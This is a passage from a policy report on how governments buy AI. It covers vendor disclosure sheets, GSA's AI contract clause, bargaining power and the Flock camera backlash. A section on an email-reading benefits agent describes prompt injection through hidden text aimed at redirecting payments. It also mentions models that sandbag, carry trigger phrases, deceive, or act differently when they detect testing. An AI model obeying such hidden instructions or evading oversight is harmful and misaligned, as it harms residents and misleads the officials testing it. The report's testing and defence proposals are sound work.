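The vendors did best at describing what their product is for, with 16 of the 39 sheets earning full marks. 22 sheets had almost no information about training data. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that customers' staff had trained the model. Ten more sheets identified the type of data but rarely explained where it came from or whom it represented.

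Of the 39 sheets, 21 reported no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned some way of measuring performance. Vendors that did give a figure tended to leave out what it was based on, as with the claim of "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, which another company or a university could have used to check them. Some answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time, which doesn't show how many of the reports were wrong.

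These vendors had joined, or wanted to join, a coalition devoted to responsible AI, so vendors outside it probably disclose less.

Vendors are reticent partly because they fear competitors will read what they disclose. The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable registry, and vendors expect that anyone can get what they write to a government through a public records request. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Small firms without a legal department were particularly cautious.

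The registry also gives vendors a reason to treat the sheet as an advertisement, since it may be the first thing a potential customer reads about them. Some buyers want an advertisement too. An official in a small city reported caring only whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. The coalition's review mainly checks that a sheet is complete, so vague answers pass as easily as precise ones.

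Some vendors don't know the answers. A company that builds its product on another developer's model may have no information about that model's training data or internal workings, and no right to demand it. Several participants suggested adding a list of common models to the sheet for vendors to choose from. This would be a modest but useful change, because a city that knew the model's name could read the results of any safety tests its developer had published.

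Kuehnert and colleagues still want governments to keep using the sheet. They argue that it works badly as an evaluation but reasonably well as a way to start a conversation with vendors. If a vendor claims to control bias through "a mandatory human review process", for example, the buyer can ask what the reviewers do. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the sheet to trap it. The researchers recommend that governments follow up on weak answers and combine the sheet with pilots, independent audits and their own tests. They also advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone.

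The argument is sensible, but the evidence that these conversations are useful is weaker than the evidence that vendors give poor answers. It comes from interviews with people who were already active in the coalition, and the study doesn't measure how often a follow-up question led to a better answer or a safer product. A frank answer in a meeting also doesn't bind the vendor unless the city writes it into the contract, so the conversation is most useful before signing, when an evasive vendor could still lose the deal.

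City employees told Johnson and colleagues that some vendors would not break down accuracy by demographic group or say whether they would train their models on city data. The outcome depended largely on the authority of the person asking. In one city, where the council had made AI review compulsory, a vendor told an IT director that basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary". Under city policy, this was not an acceptable answer, and she cancelled the purchase. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

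### Reviewing by risk in San José

San José, a California city of about a million people, reviews AI according to its risk. Kim and Kesari describe the process and recommend it to the states. A department that wants to buy an AI system submits a request to the city's Digital Privacy Office, which rates the risk. The office approves low-risk purchases without putting them in a queue. For high-risk purchases, it carries out an impact assessment and requires the vendor to complete a FactSheet. Cybersecurity and privacy staff review the documents, and the city then tests the system and continues to monitor it.

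The main advantage of sorting requests by risk is that a few people can handle many of them. The office is part of the IT department and has no separate budget line. Some of the employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed also sorted AI systems by risk, and one described telling colleagues with low-risk requests, "you'll be on your way tomorrow". Quick approvals also give departments less reason to avoid the reviewers, whom some regard as an obstacle. Under California's statewide contracts for office AI, a department rates the risk of its own use, whereas in San José the department requesting a product doesn't decide how risky it is.

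A review like this can also cover AI that the ordinary rules miss. Several cities in the study require a review for any AI, whether it comes through an RFP, on a purchasing card or for free. One city built the review into its central purchasing software, and an analyst there was fairly confident of catching any AI that came through the software. Catching it would be much harder in a city that lets its police or schools buy their own technology.

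San José's review of high-risk systems relies partly on the FactSheet, but most vendors leave out performance and training data, so the city's own tests have to fill the gaps. Kim and Kesari don't report how many systems the city has rejected or changed, so it isn't clear how demanding those tests are. Colorado's technology office assesses every state use of generative AI under a similar framework, which suggests the approach can work for a whole state, although Kim and Kesari give no results for Colorado either.

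This kind of review is hardest to apply to software a city has already approved. If a vendor adds an AI agent next year to a records system the city bought in 2021, no department will submit a request, because nobody is buying anything. The reviewers will find out when an employee notices the new feature, unless the contract requires the vendor to tell them.

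## What would an enforceable safety clause say, and could a buyer check it?

If a contract requires the vendor to announce new AI features, the city will know when to recheck its software. The city also needs to know what to check for and what it may do if it finds a fault, and both depend on the contract's wording. Lawyers usually settle that wording before anyone in the city has used the product.

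### The five parts of a clause

An enforceable clause needs a property the system must have, a measure of that property, evidence of whether the system meets the measure, a duty to retest after each update, and a remedy. For Michigan's fraud detector, the property would be correct fraud findings, and the measure might be that caseworkers agree with at least 95 of 100 findings picked at random. The evidence would be the caseworkers' own review instead of a figure from the vendor. The agency would repeat the review whenever the vendor changed the software, and would withhold payment and send no accusations until the system passed.

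A safety clause can fail because nobody can define the property it requires. "Safe" and "responsible" are obvious examples, but drafters with far more resources than a city have the same trouble. In autumn 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued an AI clause that lets the government assess language models for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who does not know exactly what the phrase means. A vendor can't design a product to meet such a term, and a buyer would struggle to prove a breach.

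An enforceable safety clause has to specify the test cases as well as the required score. A promise of 90% accuracy means much less if the vendor chooses the questions than if the test uses questions residents asked the city last year.

The duty to retest matters more for AI than for most things a city buys, because the model inside a product can change while the product's name stays the same. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a post on a personal blog about managing technology, gives an example. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 in its place. A city that had tested a product built on the older model that summer would have had an untested product by December. Zava would want the right to try the successor while the old model still runs, but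 adds that "without your own suite, an evaluation window is just a countdown". Testing tools can disappear too, since OpenAI had scheduled its model-testing service to close on 30 November as well.

Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, argues that cities should commission, evaluate and periodically recommission AI systems, as they should their streets. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) lists minimum contract terms in the same spirit, including an update schedule and "triggers for pause and rollback". Rollback, or returning to the earlier version, is a sensible demand, but it is possible only while the developer still offers that version, which is a strong reason to do the retest before the switch.

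The best remedy depends on the stage of the contract. Withholding payment works best before acceptance, because the vendor has done the work but has not been paid. Suspension works better once the system is running, provided that fees stop too and the city still has staff who can do the job by hand. Termination is the most severe remedy and usually the slowest, because contracts often require written notice and a chance to fix the fault first. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists such a period among the protections that contractors won in GSA's June draft. A period to fix the fault is fair when a vendor's report is late, but thirty days is far too long when an AI agent is altering benefit records, so the city also needs the power to switch the agent off on the first day.

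### What each kind of proof can establish

The four common kinds of evidence are attestations, acceptance tests, certificates and continuing audits. In a certificate, an independent assessor confirms that a supplier meets a published standard. In a continuing audit, the buyer or an auditor keeps checking the system's records after it goes into use.

| Kind of proof | Who checks | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
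|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Nobody outside the supplier | That the supplier made a promise | Whether the promise is true |
| Certificate | An independent assessor | That the supplier met the standard's controls when the assessor looked | Anything the standard omits, and later changes |
| Acceptance test | The buyer, or a tester it hires | How often this version failed on these cases | Other cases and the next version |
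| Continuing audit | The buyer, or an auditor | How the system has behaved in real use | Errors that the reviewers can't recognise, and harm that came before the audit |

A signed attestation is weak evidence, but it gives the buyer grounds to end the contract or sue if it turns out to be false. The buyer would not have those grounds if a salesman had said the same thing in a meeting.

The main security certificate for US state and local buyers comes from GovRAMP, a nonprofit that was called StateRAMP until 2025. It follows the model of FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services. An accredited outside assessor checks a cloud product against controls that GovRAMP takes from a catalogue by NIST, the federal standards agency. The controls cover things like who can log in, how the vendor encrypts data and how quickly it repairs known flaws. The vendor must then report regularly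 to keep its status. A state can require that status in a tender so its own staff don't have to do the review, and the vendor goes through one assessment for many customers. GovRAMP also lists products at earlier stages, so the tender should name the status it requires.

For an AI product, the certificate covers the hosting but not how the model behaves. An agent running in a cloud service with perfect encryption could still obey an instruction hidden in white text in an applicant's drawing, because the text arrives as ordinary input. GovRAMP has convened a task force on AI security to consider how its controls should apply to AI. Until a standard includes tests for hidden instructions, a buyer should treat the certificate as proof about the hosting and ask separately about the model. GSA's June draft used a certificate in this limited way. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, a contractor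 could rely on FedRAMP compliance to satisfy the duty to keep government data separate.

IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE for buying AI and automated decision systems, guides the buyer through defining the problem, planning, inviting bids, evaluating them critically and managing the contract. It sets no pass mark for the product, so a city that follows it must still decide how many errors are too many. It helps a city mostly by making someone ask the questions in the right order. Similarly, the *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics has state agencies assess the proposed use before they buy, and the vendor's model, security, bias testing and training data during the purchase, so that the answers can shape the contract's requirements.

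The GovAI Coalition, the network of governments that San José started, has written standard contract clauses for AI. The Coalition began after vendors hesitated to answer San José's questions about privacy and data, according to its *Government AI Coalition*. Its slides on the clauses list eleven requirements for contractors, including performance, human oversight, incident response, ongoing monitoring and auditing. The stated aim is to "give agencies more teeth on AI-specific issues" and to complement agencies' existing cybersecurity and privacy terms.

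Those headings cover evidence and retesting better than most of the contracts that Kim and Kesari counted. But the template serves every member agency, from a transit authority to a tax office, so it can't set a pass mark for a benefits agent, and each buyer has to write its own. It also leaves security to the existing terms, which may not cover prompt injection, as Everett's do not. None of the eleven headings is devoted to alignment, although oversight and monitoring touch on it. European public buyers have their own model clauses, written around the AI Act.

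The timing of the GovAI Coalition's review is another weak point. The Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template for agencies, requires an AI review for "all new technology procurements and data initiatives" that involve AI, which arguably leaves out an agent added through an update to existing software.

### The federal government's clause

GSA's clause binds only federal contractors, but it is the most detailed public text in the United States on buying language models. GSA published a draft in March 2026 and another in June, and received more than 75 comments over the summer. Contracting officers could use the final version as soon as GSA issued it, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA still has to take it through formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

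The clause is weakest in defining the property the model must have. A contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and must have it acknowledge uncertainty, but the text sets no threshold for any of these qualities. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an administration with a political agenda could read the words broadly and use them to coerce a vendor, although he thought the final text was much better than the drafts.

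The clause is far stronger on evidence. The government may run its own automated tests on the model for bias, falsehoods, safety problems or anything else it chooses. Zava points out that it may benchmark the system its users have, rather than a separate demonstration copy, and that the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools for this. The June draft provided for unannounced tests on benchmarks that the government would not disclose beforehand, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. This secrecy matters because a vendor that knows the questions can tune its product to answer them.

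For AI agents, the contractor must provide a summary of the intermediate actions the system recorded, the sources it retrieved, the models it passed work to and the human reviewers who had access. The drafters note that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A contractor whose product can't yet produce the summary may instead promise to use its best efforts to build the feature.

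The contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to a successor model alongside the old one for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. It must also report, within seven days of identifying it, any material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The deadline runs from discovery, so a contractor that doesn't look for such changes may have nothing to report.

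The government may "suspend use of the LLM at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order concerned. An unconditional right to suspend works well in a safety emergency because the government doesn't have to prove anything first, but an official could also use it against a vendor whose model gives unwelcome answers. A city that copies it might want to require officials to give a written reason within a few days of a suspension.

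All of these duties fall on the contractor, which is often not the developer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors assemble products around other companies' models and cannot guarantee what the developer controls. The final text addresses much of this objection. When a third party withdraws a model, the contractor need only give notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the replacement.

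The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that contractors must report material violations to the government within 72 hours and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. To show compliance, contractors pass the terms down to subcontractors, collect attestations from them and document their own due diligence. So even a buyer this large relies on signed statements for the part of the supply chain that provides the model.

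A city could get these terms by buying through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which states and cities may buy IT. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule in November. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "Government" to include any body with authority to buy through GSA, which would have given a county the same rights as a federal department. A county should confirm that its order carries those rights before relying on them.

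### A security clause for an agent that reads email

Suppose a county wants an AI agent to read the 50,000 emails that residents send its benefits office each month. The agent can look up and edit residents' records, for instance to enter a new address. The obvious danger is prompt injection, in which someone sends an email, or gives a resident a letter to forward, with invisible text that instructs the agent to pay a family's benefits into another account.

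A first attempt at a clause might be that the agent must not follow instructions contained in emails. That fails at once, because "please change my address" is an instruction in an email and the county bought the agent to follow it. The property has to turn on who is entitled to the change. A better version, with all five parts, could read:

> The agent must not change a benefit record or disclose its contents unless the person who holds the record requests it and the county has verified that person's identity. Text in an email or attachment does not alter this rule, whether or not a human reader could see the text. Before acceptance, a tester chosen by the county will send the agent 300 emails with hidden instructions, mixed with 300 ordinary requests, in a copy of the live system with invented residents. The vendor will not see the emails in advance. The agent passes if it makes no forbidden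 change or disclosure and handles at least 95% of the ordinary requests correctly. The vendor must give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, its instructions or its tools, and the county may repeat the test before the change takes effect. The county may suspend the agent at any time, and may terminate the contract without charge if the agent fails twice. It owes no fee until the agent passes or during a suspension.

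The test includes ordinary requests because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A short program can do most of the marking by comparing the records before and after each email.

If an agent withstands 300 independent attacks without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that the agent survives *n* independent attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean result, the tester can reject any value of *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The chance is exactly 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

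If all 50,000 monthly emails carried an attack, a 1% failure rate would mean 500 wrongful changes or leaks a month. Most residents' mail is harmless, so the usual number would be far smaller. But attackers decide how many hostile emails to send, and someone who sends 300 to an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A county that wanted to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, or five failures in 50,000 hostile emails, would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At an assumed five cents a trial, the model fees would be $1,500, but someone would also have to write the attacks and build the copy of the system. Making the trials independent is harder. If a tester produces 30,000 emails by changing the names and dates in 20 attacks, the results show little more than how the agent handles those 20 attacks.

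The vendor could fairly object to a rule that allows no failures. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 attacks, ten times better than the county requires, would still have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. The contract could allow one failure if the tester ran about 47,000 trials, which would support the same bound of 1 in 10,000.

Even the larger test is optimistic, because the rule of three assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Real attackers can try one wording after another until something works and then use it on every family in the county, at which point the average failure rate hardly matters. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had originally reported that almost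 no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

A better acceptance test would therefore also give skilled testers a period, perhaps two weeks, to attack the agent, adapting to its responses and earning a bonus for each success. This wouldn't produce a failure rate, but a successful attack would show the county that the agent is unsafe as it stands. If every attack failed, the county would learn only that these testers couldn't get through in two weeks, which is still more useful than results from 30,000 emails on a fixed list.

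The county can also limit the damage a successful attack does. For example, it could deny the agent's account permission to change bank details. The records software enforces this limit the same way every time, whatever the model outputs, so one blocked attempt is better evidence than thousands of refusals by the model. A technician can check the limit in an afternoon by trying to change bank details with the agent's login.

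### Which alignment demands can anyone check?

Security testers can imitate an attacker, but alignment testers have no comparable opponent to imitate. A clause requiring the AI to be "aligned with the county's intentions" would be hard to check, as would a clause against ideological content. Some narrower requirements are quite easy to check.

The county can check the limits on the agent's permissions, such as those on bank details. It can also require logs and compare them with the audit trail that the records software keeps independently. If the agent's log lists 212 address changes on a day when the audit trail shows 215, someone should investigate the other three. The comparison needs a separate source because the agent's log can't be used to confirm its own accuracy.

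Human approval is easier to require than to do well. If one email in five asks for a change, staff would have to review 10,000 proposals a month. At two minutes each, that is 333 hours, or slightly more than two full-time jobs. If a county assigns only a half-time position to this work, staff will approve proposals without reading them. The county can test for this by planting some wrong proposals in the queue and counting how many staff approve, and the contract could require the vendor to provide a way to do so.

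The county can partly check whether the vendor reports incidents. During the trial, it can cause a fault on purpose and measure how long the vendor takes to report it. In real use, it will learn that the vendor failed to report an incident only if it finds the incident in its own logs or hears about it from another customer.

The county can also check a clause that requires the agent to be honest about what it has verified. In the test copy, the county can disconnect the database that confirms a resident's income, give the agent 300 cases that need it, and count how often the agent reports having checked. Any such report is false, and the county can tell this without understanding the model. By the same arithmetic, finding no false reports in 300 cases would still be consistent with a rate of 1%.

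A county can't check some other requirements itself, but the developer or a specialist evaluator could. These concern whether the model hides abilities when tested, whether a secret phrase in its training data changes how it acts, and whether it will deceive people to finish a task. Checking them can require access to the model's internals and training records, versions with the safeguards removed, and researchers who specialize in this work. A county can ask for the results. The contract could require the vendor to name the exact model and version, supply the developer's safety report for it, and state which outside evaluators examined it. Vendors' FactSheets seldom contain that much. The county also needs its own test, because the safety report would cover the model under the developer's conditions, and the vendor's instructions, tools and data can change how the model behaves.

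Nobody can yet reliably check a demand that an agent keep to the county's intentions in situations no test included, report its actual reasoning, or act the same way when it believes nobody is watching. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in late 2026 that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and are becoming harder to monitor. This also weakens the acceptance test, because the rule of three assumes that the agent treats test emails like real ones, and an agent that can tell invented residents from real ones may not.

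Continuing audit has an advantage here because it uses real cases, so the agent has no test to notice. Staff could redo 300 of the month's 10,000 changes by hand, picked at random after the agent had finished. If they found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 changes a month. A year of clean audits would lower that limit to less than 0.1%, as long as the model stayed the same, but an update would restart the count. An audit also catches only mistakes that a person redoing the work would recognise.

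Where a county cannot get proof, it can ask the vendor to take responsibility instead. The contract could make the vendor pay for any wrongful change to a record and any false report about the agent's own work, whatever the cause. The county would then have to show only that the change or false report happened, and could leave the vendor and developer to work out why. This works only if the vendor can pay. A firm with five employees could not cover a month of misdirected benefits for several thousand families, so the clause would need to be backed by insurance.

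## How much bargaining power does a local buyer have?

A county can ask a vendor to pay for every wrongful change its AI agent makes to a benefit record, but the vendor has to agree. City employees often told Johnson and colleagues that they lacked leverage over AI vendors. A city can estimate much of its leverage with arithmetic before negotiations start.

### What the vendor stands to lose

A vendor compares the cost of meeting a demand with the profit it would lose by refusing. For example, a $1 million contract at a 30% margin earns the vendor $300,000. If meeting the demand would cost $3 million, perhaps because engineers must rebuild the way the product logs its actions, one buyer of that size can't make it worthwhile. The vendor would only break even with ten such buyers, so more than ten have to act together. The contract size is realistic, since Kim and Kesari put the median value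 of the state AI contracts in EPIC's collection at about $1 million. If that sum covers the seven years an average contract lasts, the vendor makes about $43,000 a year in profit from a typical agency.

The calculation assumes that every buyer would leave if refused, and vendors know that most would not. If a vendor puts the chance of a buyer leaving at one in four, each buyer's threat is worth only $75,000, and more than 40 buyers would be needed to justify the $3 million.

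How likely a buyer is to leave depends on whether a rival sells something comparable and on the cost of switching. When Berkeley's police oversight board reviewed a proposed contract with Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras, it listed the costs of switching as retraining, new hardware, rewritten policies and data transfer (City of Berkeley, 2026). If switching would cost a city $400,000 and its officials value the safety term they want at less than that, the city will stay, and an experienced salesperson will probably guess this.

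The cost of complying varies even more than the profit at stake. A demand the vendor already meets for another customer costs the vendor almost nothing. If a big city has already paid for a detailed activity log, the vendor can switch it on for a town of 5,000 people in a few minutes. A small buyer can therefore get a strong term if it knows the term exists, which is a good reason for cities to publish their contracts. The most expensive demands change the product for every customer, because the vendor has to consider those who liked it as it was.

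### Vendors that need cities and developers that don't

Some companies sell mainly to the public sector. Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras, SoundThinking makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, and Tyler Technologies makes software for courts, tax offices and permit departments. If police departments and city halls stopped buying from them, they would have few other customers. But such a company may not depend on any particular city. One with 5,000 public customers can refuse almost any single customer's demands, and has to worry only when many might leave together.

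Developers of the most capable AI models sell mostly to businesses and consumers. Suppose California bought a seat for each of its roughly 200,000 civil servants at an assumed $120 a year. The developer would receive $24 million in revenue and, at the same 30% margin, make $7.2 million in profit. That profit would easily cover $3 million of engineering for a change that affected only California's accounts. Now suppose the state wanted a change to the model itself, which required the same engineering but drove away 0.1% of the developer's other business. A developer with an assumed $20 billion in revenue would lose $20 million in sales and $6 million in profit. The total cost would be $9 million, more than the profit from California's seats, so the developer would do better to refuse.

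These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is real. Even a very large state is most likely to win demands that a developer can meet through settings, logs and reports. Alignment requirements are harder to win because many concern the behavior of the model itself, which every customer shares.

A large budget doesn't always get a buyer what it wants either. Anthropic refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses of its models, and the US Defense Department, a far larger customer than any city, responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. California's new certification rules for AI vendors apply to sales to state agencies, which are a small part of the state's economy. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), a commentary that recounts the Defense Department dispute, therefore overstates the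 state's power when it claims that vendors can't afford to walk away because the rules control access to the world's fourth-largest economy.

### Why cities left Flock Safety

The best recent test of local bargaining power is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras photograph passing vehicles and use machine learning to read their plates. Police search the images to find stolen cars, suspects and missing people, and can also search images from other agencies' cameras. By early 2026 Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to Michigan Public (2026). It also sells to shops and homeowners' associations, but its business centres on police.

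The shared searches caused the first crisis. In August 2025 an audit by Illinois's secretary of state found that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection search data on Illinois drivers, which state law forbids (The Record, *License-plate reader company pauses work with federal agencies after backlash*). 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* showed the extent of the access, and one police department told 404 Media it had not understood that it was sharing data with the agency. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), admitted to limited pilots with two federal agencies, which the company paused, and said that some of its public statements had been inaccurate.

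Flock reduced customers' control under its standard contract while they were asking for more. Stanley (2026), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), compared versions of the contract from the seven months up to February 2026. He found that Flock had dropped a flat promise not to sell customer data and added a perpetual right to use the data to improve its services, even after a city had left. Flock also widened its protection from liability, required private arbitration under Georgia law, and made it harder for a city to end a contract that its council declined to fund.

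Police officers' behaviour made things worse. The Washington Post found nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras, many to track partners, former partners or relatives (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees in one week in August 2026.

Cities gave different reasons for leaving Flock. Mountain View, California, voted unanimously to end its contract over unauthorised access, according to *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026). Oak Park, Illinois, cancelled eight cameras after an audit found too few safeguards, while San Marcos and Hays County in Texas had asked for evidence that the cameras worked and received none, according to the digital rights group EFF. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November 2026 to shut its cameras off, according to *San Diego Ends Flock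 Contract* (2026), published by the campaign site DeFlock The USA. Lincoln Park, a suburb of Detroit, covered its cameras with black plastic bags while its council considered the matter.

Nobody has an exact count of the agencies that have cancelled, suspended, rejected or switched off Flock Safety's cameras. Rankin and Lauer cite a tracker by DeFlock, a campaign group, which listed more than 50 between January and mid-August 2026. Secure Justice, a privacy nonprofit, counted 165 in nearly eight months, according to TechSpot (2026). Timing explains some of the difference. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that Secure Justice recorded more than 90 terminations in August alone. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes sheriffs and other institutions, and its dates are approximate. Both groups want the cameras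 removed, but their lists name the places, so anyone can check them.

Even the higher count is only about 3% of Flock's customers. The company said in the summer that new city partnerships were outpacing non-renewals by about ten to one. By December it was cutting 391 of its 1,409 jobs after slower-than-expected growth, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) connects the layoffs with the controversies and lost contracts, although Flock did not blame the misuse cases. Investors had valued the company at $8.4 billion in April. That valuation depends on future customers, so a city that cancels in public can cost the vendor much more than its own $300,000 if other councils follow or never sign.

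### What Flock changed

Flock announced new safeguards on 13 August 2026 and new standard terms eight days later. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) describes the safeguards. *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026), by the company's chief legal officer, explains the terms and credits both customers' negotiations and the company's critics.

| Complaint | What Flock changed | What remained |
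|---|---|---|
| Flock keeps data on innocent drivers | It cut the default period from 30 days to 7 | Existing customers keep their current period unless they choose to change it |
| Outside agencies search for purposes the city opposes | Each customer can choose which offences outsiders may search for | The filter relies on officers to give the true reason |
| Officers look up people they know | Flock will require case codes and an audit tool by the end of 2026, and will lock out suspicious users | Officers still need no warrant, and no outsider has evaluated the audit tool |
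| Flock could sell or disclose data | It restored the promise not to sell, and gave up its right to disclose data to agencies in emergencies | Customers with separately negotiated contracts don't get the new terms |
| Contracts are hard to leave | Flock removed wording that limited a council's freedom to stop funding | Haley announces no change to arbitration or to the perpetual licence |

The audit tool and lockouts are protections against misuse. Flock also made multi-factor login compulsory and hired an outside firm, Bishop Fox, to test its security. No national law required any of this. Besides cancellations, the company faced pressure from newspaper investigations and bills filed in Congress. The governors of Texas and Florida added restrictions two weeks later.

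Several of the protections may be weak. Marlow, also of the ACLU, says that Flock introduced a tool in June 2025 to block improper searches, and that officers got past it by typing "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason. The new case codes should be harder to fake because they come from the department's own records system, provided the software checks them. Marlow adds that arrests don't show how well the audit tool works. Without knowing how many officers misuse the cameras, nobody can say whether it catches 95% of them or 5%. A city could find out by having trusted staff run improper searches and counting how many the tool flags, the same planted-error method that works for human reviewers.

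Under Haley's new terms, questionnaires also do not alter the agreement between Flock and its customer. A city could treat Flock's answers to safety questions, or the contents of an AI FactSheet, as promises only if it copied them into the contract.

Leaving a contract can be difficult even after a city votes to cancel it. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) reports that Plymouth cancelled its contract with Flock after the company's cameras wrongly flagged a motoring journalist. A month later, Flock still had not said when it would remove the equipment, and the police chief unplugged the cameras. A city buying any system with hardware should make sure it can switch the system off without the vendor's help.

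### What Los Angeles asked for

The Los Angeles Police Department is among Flock's largest government customers, but as far as the public record shows, it did not get the contract terms it demanded. In April 2026 a police commander told the city's Board of Police Commissioners that the department would refuse a new contract unless it established that the department owned the data, as Knock LA reported. The department also wanted Flock to pay civil penalties if data reached outside agencies that did not follow local rules, according to Fox LA's *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements*. An inspector general's audit strengthened the department's case by finding that, over two months, it had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly identified as stolen.

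The talks failed, and the contract expired on 11 July. The city could already get plate data from Axon and Motorola instead (Fortune, 2026). But the police department was still negotiating a new contract with Flock, according to Los Angeles Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026), and in early September a police spokesperson said there was no deal yet.

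Los Angeles was a huge customer by number of cameras, but the contract under negotiation was for $1, so Flock had almost no contract revenue to lose by refusing a penalty clause. It did risk losing a famous customer and the data from hundreds of cameras, which other agencies may want to search. But accepting the clause could have been expensive, especially if every other city then asked for one, so it isn't surprising that Flock held out.

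Part of the department's demand reached other cities anyway. Six weeks after the contract lapsed, Flock's new standard terms classed customer data as the customer's confidential information and made unauthorised sharing a breach on its face, which entitles the customer to the remedies in the agreement. Flock did not add civil penalties, which could have cost it money each time something went wrong. Haley doesn't name Los Angeles, so the city's influence is a guess, but the pattern is what we would expect from the arithmetic, since the wording Flock did accept cost it little.

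Denver did better by going to a competitor. In February 2026 its mayor, who had approved a new Flock contract over objections the year before, announced that the city would use Axon instead. According to Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026), the new contract was to forbid sharing the city's data with federal authorities. Denver asked for its terms while Axon still had a contract to win. Axon already supplied the city's body cameras and stored the footage, which probably made the switch cheaper than moving to a new supplier. But Denver now depends on one company for more of its police technology, and may find its next demand harder to make.

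### Buying together

Cities can join forces to try to reach the number of buyers they need. The GovAI Coalition now has more than 3,000 members from 900 government agencies, according to Kim and Kesari. Vendors cannot sit on its procurement committee. In April 2026, San José's council approved the Coalition's move to become an independent nonprofit, which could let it have its own staff and budget and depend less on one city's priorities.

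If 20 of those 900 agencies each had a $1 million contract with the same vendor, the profit at stake would be $6 million, twice the cost of the $3 million change. The Coalition has enough members to obtain changes that none could obtain alone. But it supplies templates, while each member signs its own contract and decides whether to walk away. This creates a free-rider problem. A city that keeps its contract while 19 others threaten to leave gets the improved product without risk. If every city reasons this way, nobody threatens to leave, and the vendor can ignore the template.

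A joint tender solves much of this problem, because all the buyers set the same requirement at once and a vendor that fails it loses all of them. Cooperative purchasing already provides a way to do this, and states used it to sign most of the AI contracts in EPIC's collection. Kim and Kesari report that the ten largest vendors in that collection together held contracts worth up to $715 million. At a 30% margin, each vendor would make up to about $21 million in profit on average, seven times the $3 million cost of the change. Many of these vendors, such as Deloitte and Accenture, sell several products to the same governments, so a state could also apply its demands to all of those products at once.

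A vendor will give the total less weight, however, because eligible states don't have to join a shared contract. The lead state negotiates on behalf of the others but can promise only its own purchases. It would have more bargaining power if a group of states agreed beforehand to buy a minimum amount from whichever vendor met their safety terms, and nothing from vendors that didn't.

Shared contracts also spread mistakes, since the governments that join often adopt them unchanged. If a lead state forgets to require a test for hidden instructions in emails, and 30 other states adopt its contract, 31 states have an untested agent. An attacker who finds wording that works in one state can try it in all the others right away. Separate contracts would probably have been weak too, but they would have led to a mix of products and settings, so a single attack would have been less likely to work everywhere.

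The benefit and the risk both come from everybody copying one contract, so it makes sense to put more effort into that contract. The joining states could pay for a shared security tester. If the test cost $300,000, 30 states would pay $10,000 each, much less than any of them would spend doing the work alone.

### Do one buyer's terms become everyone's?

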